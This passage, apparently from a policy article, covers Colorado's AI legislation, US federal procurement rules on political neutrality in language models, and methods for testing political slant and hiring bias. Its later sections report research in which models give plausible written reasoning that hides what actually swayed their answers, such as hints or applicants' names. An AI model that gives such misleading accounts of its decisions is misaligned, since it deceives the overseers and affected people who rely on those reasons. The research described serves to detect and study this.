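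The October draft also requires companies to name their sources of personal data, including data brokers, courts and employers. Crenshaw considers this unworkable for companies with many suppliers, and tracing data through several brokers may well be difficult. Crenshaw would let companies give categories such as "public records" instead, but an applicant whose file contains someone else's eviction needs to know which source to contact.

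Business groups also want more time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The department has said only that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. By contrast, a lawyer for EPIC, a privacy group, testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

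Only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general acts, if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible and the violation was not knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers landlords, employers, lenders and schools statewide. If the department relies on complaints, as New York's agency did, it will probably miss many of the companies that send no notices.

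### Why Colorado replaced the law

Polis signed the 2024 act "with reservations" and asked legislators and industry to improve it over the next two years, according to Health Law Advisor's *Colorado SB 24-205 on the Verge of Addressing AI Risk*. Companies objected to the cost, and many in the technology industry warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

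Critics also called the act vague. A landlord with an impact ratio of 0.85 could not have known from the text whether it had used reasonable care. The act did presume reasonable care if a company carried out the listed duties, such as the impact assessment. It also recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guides for the risk programme, but these cover how to manage risks and do not specify how large a disparity is acceptable.

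The federal government objected to the law's purpose. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's law and claimed that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. It also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 act and its concept of algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

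The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination weakens the claim about false results, because it covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. A difference between groups that a landlord could justify under other law did not count. A cautious company might still have made its predictions less accurate to avoid a dispute over what was lawful. Critics could more easily attack the definition's exception for companies that used AI to widen their pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", since it allowed companies to treat groups differently for some purposes but not others.

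The replacement grew out of a proposal by a working group on AI policy. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes several features now in the 2026 act, including keeping records for three years and allowing notices to differ by sector. Taft describes the act as the result of several years of negotiation between supporters of stronger consumer protection and those worried about costs.

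The 2026 act doesn't use the term "algorithmic discrimination", so it removed the main target of xAI's lawsuit. The lawsuit could still delay the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In October, Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline in *A view from DC* (2026), and companies would be wise to prepare for that date.

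### Is existing discrimination law enough?

Supporters of the 2026 act can point out that it does not legalise any discrimination. It confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under state law, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and that using an automated tool is no defence. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that liability depends on each company's share of fault, and that a company cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other party. For example, if a court found the developer 70% at fault and the landlord 30%, the developer could not rely on a clause that made the landlord pay everything. This gives developers a reason to test the tenant-screening tools they sell.

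Courts have already dealt with such tools under older laws. In 2022 tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a screening company, alleging that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to change how it screens voucher holders.

Consumer and civil-rights advocates reply that someone has to discover the discrimination before anyone can sue. In our example, an applicant with a dismissed eviction case sees one score and one reason. The applicant would need data on hundreds of others to find out that such cases exclude three times as many people from group B as from group A, and only the landlord and the developer have that data. The 2024 act would have required those companies to look for discrimination and to tell the attorney general if they found it. This matters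 more now that federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact, because enforcement depends more on private lawsuits and state authorities.

I think the critics are right that this is the main loss, since most of what the 2024 act prohibited was already illegal.

The 2024 act would not have been a strong check, though. It let companies assess themselves and gave the public no right to see the assessments, and a company that tested thoroughly risked having to report itself.

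### California, Texas and Illinois

Other states have different rules. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when a tool replaces human decision-making. Our tool would fall outside California's rules, but not necessarily Colorado's, if a property manager understands the score, weighs it against other information and can change the decision. Where California's rules do apply, they go further than Colorado's, because a business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Since 1 January 2026, Texas has banned AI systems developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent, so an impact ratio of 0.73 would not be enough to show a violation. Since the same date, Illinois has barred employers from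 using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever they intended, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. The Illinois law covers only employment, so it would apply to a landlord's hiring software but not to its tenant screening.

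## US federal purchasing: political neutrality as a contract term for language models

The Trump administration opposed Colorado's 2024 act partly because it thought a ban on algorithmic discrimination could make models produce false results. Its rules for buying language models reflect the same concern. Federal agencies may buy only models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which mostly target political bias.

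The standards come from Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

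The ban covers only judgments that developers build into a model on purpose. But a model can also pick up a slant from its training text without anyone intending it, and it would still not be neutral.

### Political slant and group discrimination

Credit and hiring laws cover how a system treats groups of people, so a tester compares outcomes such as approval rates. Political slant concerns the content of a model's answers. A model could be fair in one respect and not in the other. For example, it could rank male and female job applicants fairly but write better arguments for one party's immigration policy than for the other's.

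The order's definition of DEI includes both discrimination by race or sex, which older laws already forbid in many settings, and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It also includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, in the images it produced.

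That definition could make vendors nervous about correcting a group disparity. Suppose a hiring model recommends qualified men more often than qualified women, and the vendor retrains it to close the gap. A hostile official might call this manipulating representation, even though the vendor sees it as removing discrimination. The vendor has the better argument, because the retrained model overlooks fewer qualified women, but the vendor needs group-bias test results to prove this.

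### What vendors have to disclose

The White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets no test or pass mark. Agencies must instead collect enough information from the vendor to judge whether a model complies. The memo, known as M-26-04, has two levels of disclosure:

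| Level | What the agency requests |
|---|---|
| Minimum | The acceptable use policy |
| Minimum | A model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores |
| Minimum | Resources for users, such as tutorials |
| Minimum | A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles |
| Enhanced: training and instructions | Steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters, adversarial testing, training done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign rules |
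| Enhanced: evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, and benchmark scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions |
| Enhanced: controls | Tools for adding the agency's own instructions, comparing models and showing sources |
| Enhanced: third-party changes | Filters, instructions or extra training added by a vendor that didn't develop the model |

The order lets vendors meet the neutrality standard partly by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. An ideological judgment may therefore be acceptable if users can see it.

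The minimum level probably changes little for large developers, which already publish most of these documents and prepare similar ones under EU law. The enhanced level matters more because the vendor must have run a bias test of its choice. Agencies decide when to ask for the enhanced level. The memo suggests that chatbots for the public may need it, and that neutrality will matter less for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

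The memo covers models inside other software. It does not cover AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration, or national security systems, where it only encourages agencies to apply the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Agencies should also make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a problem. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model.

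### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, adds a contract clause requiring that, by default, a model "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. If a contractor doesn't correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions of the system or record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation.

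The department treats political slant and group bias as separate things to test for. The letter defines bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness in outcomes, which is close to the word's older meaning, and refers to the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably.

The word "viewpoint" is a problem for an agency that deals with energy. A truthful model asked whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming will answer yes, and that answer disfavours a viewpoint. The clause would be workable if the department read it as covering only disputes over values, such as whether to tax carbon, but the wording doesn't contain that limit.

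The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories. The department found it too complex to apply the policy to research and promised separate guidance.

### How the GSA clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its wording can affect far more sales. GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared it with a second draft from June and found that GSA had become stricter only on neutrality. The final version came out at the end of September.

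| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually and objectively |
| Ideology | No dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No "ideological dogmas" | Ban on partisan or ideological judgments removed |
| Government's own tests | Allowed, and GSA need not reveal them | Allowed, but GSA must reveal them if it penalises a contractor for bias | Allowed |
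| Cost of removing a model after termination | Contractor pays | Contractor pays up to a percentage set in each contract | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

Vendors had two main objections to the June draft. The first was that nobody could test for neutrality as GSA described it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) called terms such as "nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective, and warned that contracting officers would interpret them differently. It also objected to the rule that a model "must be truthful", because every language model sometimes makes things up. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones.

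The other objection was that the clause often put the duty on the wrong company. Suppose a contractor builds a benefits chatbot on another developer's model. The contractor controls the system prompt and the documents the chatbot can search, but any slant may come from training it had no part in. The Coalition wanted contractors to be liable only for problems linked to their own actions. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. Nvidia worried instead that duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see government data.

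Civil liberties groups also objected to the neutrality wording. EPIC (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked GSA to remove the principles, calling them ill-defined.

GSA largely conceded in the final clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause applies only when the government itself is buying AI, and passes duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. It took effect on 19 October as a deviation from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature.

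GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, welcomed the changes as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is", but noted that the executive order still binds GSA.

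The Pentagon took a different approach three weeks later. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that makes compliance mandatory and provides three templates. Officials use the first to choose which disclosures they need, the second to request them from bidders and the third to write the principles into the contract. They can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same chatbot to all three agencies could therefore face a strict neutrality warranty, a duty to make reasonable efforts at factual answers, and whatever terms a particular Pentagon office writes.

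### How testers measure political slant

Early researchers often gave language models political questionnaires. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that this method is unreliable, because models gave different answers when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option. Their answers also changed with the wording used to force a choice. Few people use chatbots to fill in questionnaires, so these tests also don't reflect ordinary use.

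Testers can instead send a model two requests that differ only in their political side, and compare the answers. Suppose the requests are "Write a short speech for raising the federal minimum wage" and "Write a short speech against raising the federal minimum wage". An invented model produces these results:

| | For raising it | Against raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused? | No | No |
| Sentences that support the requested side | 9 | 6 |
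| Sentences that support the other side | 0 | 3 |
| Grade for helpfulness, out of 5 | 5 | 3 |

The model added objections to the second speech but not to the first, a gap of 2 points in favour of raising the minimum wage. A reader who saw only the second speech might miss this and think it was balanced.

One pair is weak evidence, because a model can write a different speech each time. Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs on different topics, and the grader finds 120 even, 50 that favour the left and 30 that favour the right. The model scores 60% for even-handedness. If each of the 80 uneven pairs were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time, so the model probably leans left. A buyer needs to know how the uneven pairs split as well as the score, because a model with 120 even pairs and 80 that all favour the left would also score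 60%, despite its much stronger slant.

Evaluators need to count refusals separately for each side. A model that refuses 2% of requests from the left and 14% from the right has the same average refusal rate, 8%, as one that refuses 8% of each. The overall rate also matters, because a model that refused every political request would treat both sides equally but be useless to a speechwriter.

Another language model usually does the grading because people are slow and expensive. Pairing cancels out some of the grader's errors. If the grader takes a point off every speech about wages, both grades fall and the gap stays at 2. But if it takes a point only off speeches against a higher minimum wage, because it rates those arguments as less convincing, the measured gap will be 2 when the true gap is 1.

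### What the published tests found

OpenAI published its test in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had one of its own models grade the answers. The grader checked for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, and charged liberal prompts produced more than charged conservative ones.

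OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers were about other subjects, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's test, from November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers from six models:

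| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much, especially because some models ran with a system prompt and others did not. Models that scored similarly here differed on other measures. For example, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%.

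A company that grades its own product has a conflict of interest, though Anthropic's grader ranked two competitors highest. Anthropic also published its prompts and method, and checked the grader against others. On individual pairs, Sonnet 4.5's grades matched GPT-5's 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. This shows that the model graders are consistent, but not that they are neutral, since they were trained on much of the same text and may share a slant.

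Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided this problem in 2025 by having about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant. But the study measures perceptions, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who believes the opposite.

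Another independent test, Röttger and colleagues' IssueBench (2025), is far larger. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with about 3,900 writing requests based on real conversations, which makes nearly 2.5 million prompts. The models had similar slants. On the issues compared with US opinion, they were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic tested whether a model helps both sides equally when asked, whereas IssueBench also tested which side a model takes when the user doesn't specify one. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so an agency that buys a model to draft public information should ask for results from both. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the agency should also ask for results on the version it will receive.

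### Is there a neutral baseline?

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality in AI is impossible, because developers choose the training data and users judge answers by their own beliefs. Even vocabulary can signal a side, as with "estate tax" and "death tax". The political centre also differs between countries, so an answer about health insurance that seems moderate in the United States may seem very conservative in Sweden. If no position is neutral, a contract that requires neutrality lets the government decide what counts as slant, and a new administration could decide differently.

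But a tester can compare two answers without deciding where the political centre is. In the minimum wage example, a tester can see that the model undermined only one of the two speeches without knowing the right wage. Fisher and colleagues accept something close to this, since they propose ways to approximate neutrality. The vendors are therefore right that neutrality as worded in GSA's June text is untestable, but narrower promises can be tested, such as a limit on the difference in refusal rates between the two sides.

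This reply still depends on judgment, because someone has to choose the pairs. Testers who use a pair about the minimum wage assume that both sides deserve equal help. But if one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, the truth-seeking principle requires unequal answers. Testers therefore have to separate disputes over values from disputes over facts, and many political arguments contain both.

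They also have to decide whether to reveal the test. A vendor can train a model to do well on published pairs without making it more even-handed elsewhere, but it can't prepare for a secret standard or easily challenge the result. GSA could address much of the vendors' objection by publishing its method, its topics and a sample of pairs, and keeping the rest hidden until after the test.

### Group bias in hiring decisions

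A politically even-handed model can still rank job applicants unfairly. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put different names on more than 500 real résumés and had three language models rank them for jobs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found bias in the opposite direction in 2025. They asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whether to interview applicants whose names suggested a race and sex. With simple instructions, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of a company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of applicants, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Telling the models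 not to discriminate didn't reliably remove this bias.

The models in Wilson and Caliskan's study converted documents into numbers and compared them, while those in Karvonen and Marks's study wrote out a decision. Together, the studies suggest that a buyer can't assume the direction of a bias or rely on a test with unrealistically simple prompts.

Karvonen and Marks also looked at the reasoning a model wrote before its decisions. The model cited ordinary grounds, such as experience and skills, and its reasoning did not reveal the influence of race or sex. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 applications twice, changing only the name, and the model invites 300 applicants under the first set of names and 360 under the second. In 100 cases only the second name gets an invitation, and in 40 cases only the first does. Chance alone would split these 140 cases about evenly, so the name clearly matters.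 But each of the 140 decisions can come with a sensible comment about the applicant's experience, so nobody could find the bias by reading the comments one at a time.

New York's audits would record the different selection rates but couldn't show that the name caused them. The tester can show this because only the name changed.

### Can a model explain its own answers?

The hiring result is a problem for any law that requires true reasons for a decision. A lender that copied a model's written reasoning into a refusal notice might list factors that had little to do with the decision. GSA's drafts required systems to summarise their intermediate steps from input to output. Such a summary helps an official see which documents a system retrieved, but a model's explanation of why it reached a conclusion is much weaker evidence.

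Researchers test models' explanations of their answers by adding something to a question that they know will affect the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible justifications for the wrong answers. The researchers checked 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned what had influenced the model.

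Newer models write long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning shows what influenced the answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model chose C only when it saw the hint, the hint had influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

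Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks that required several written steps. This finding is more encouraging for complicated calculations than for hiring, because a model can prefer one applicant's name over another's without writing anything down.

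In 2026, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such hidden influences. Their software proposes features that might matter, changes them in the input, and reports those that alter the model's decision but don't appear in its reasoning. In tests on hiring, loans and university admissions, it found known biases by sex and race, and others that nobody had specified in advance, such as one based on whether an applicant spoke Spanish. A vendor could run this kind of test on a finished product without access to the model's internals.

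### What a look inside the model could add

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model generated a description of the carry-the-one method taught in school, which is correct but isn't the method it had used. The researchers got satisfying results from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

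Internal inspection can also help to correct a bias. Karvonen and Marks found the internal signals that differed with applicants' race and sex, and neutralised them. In a toy model with two internal numbers, applicants with names common among white people might average (4, 1) and those with names common among Black people (2, 1). Only the first number differs, so the software sets it to 3 for everyone. An applicant at (4.5, 7) becomes (3, 7), and the second number, which might represent experience, stays the same. Real models have thousands of such numbers, and the signal is spread over many of them. Editing open models this way cut the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, usually below 1, with little loss of general ability.

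Political slant can leave similar traces. Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein reported in 2025 that they could predict US politicians' positions on a left–right scale from the internal activity of small open models that were imitating them. Changing that activity made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative. But a model needs to represent political positions to describe them accurately, so finding such a signal doesn't prove that the model is slanted. To show slant, a tester also has to change the signal and check whether the model's ordinary answers change.

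By late 2026, an agency could use these methods as a second check when a model's answers look biased and its stated reasons don't explain why. The main obstacle is access, because the agency needs either the model's weights or a developer willing to run the analysis. M-26-04 tells agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable, and neither the memo nor the Energy Department's clause requires vendors to inspect a model's internals. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could do the analysis itself. Buyers of closed models will mostly have to use tests that change the prompt and compare the answers.
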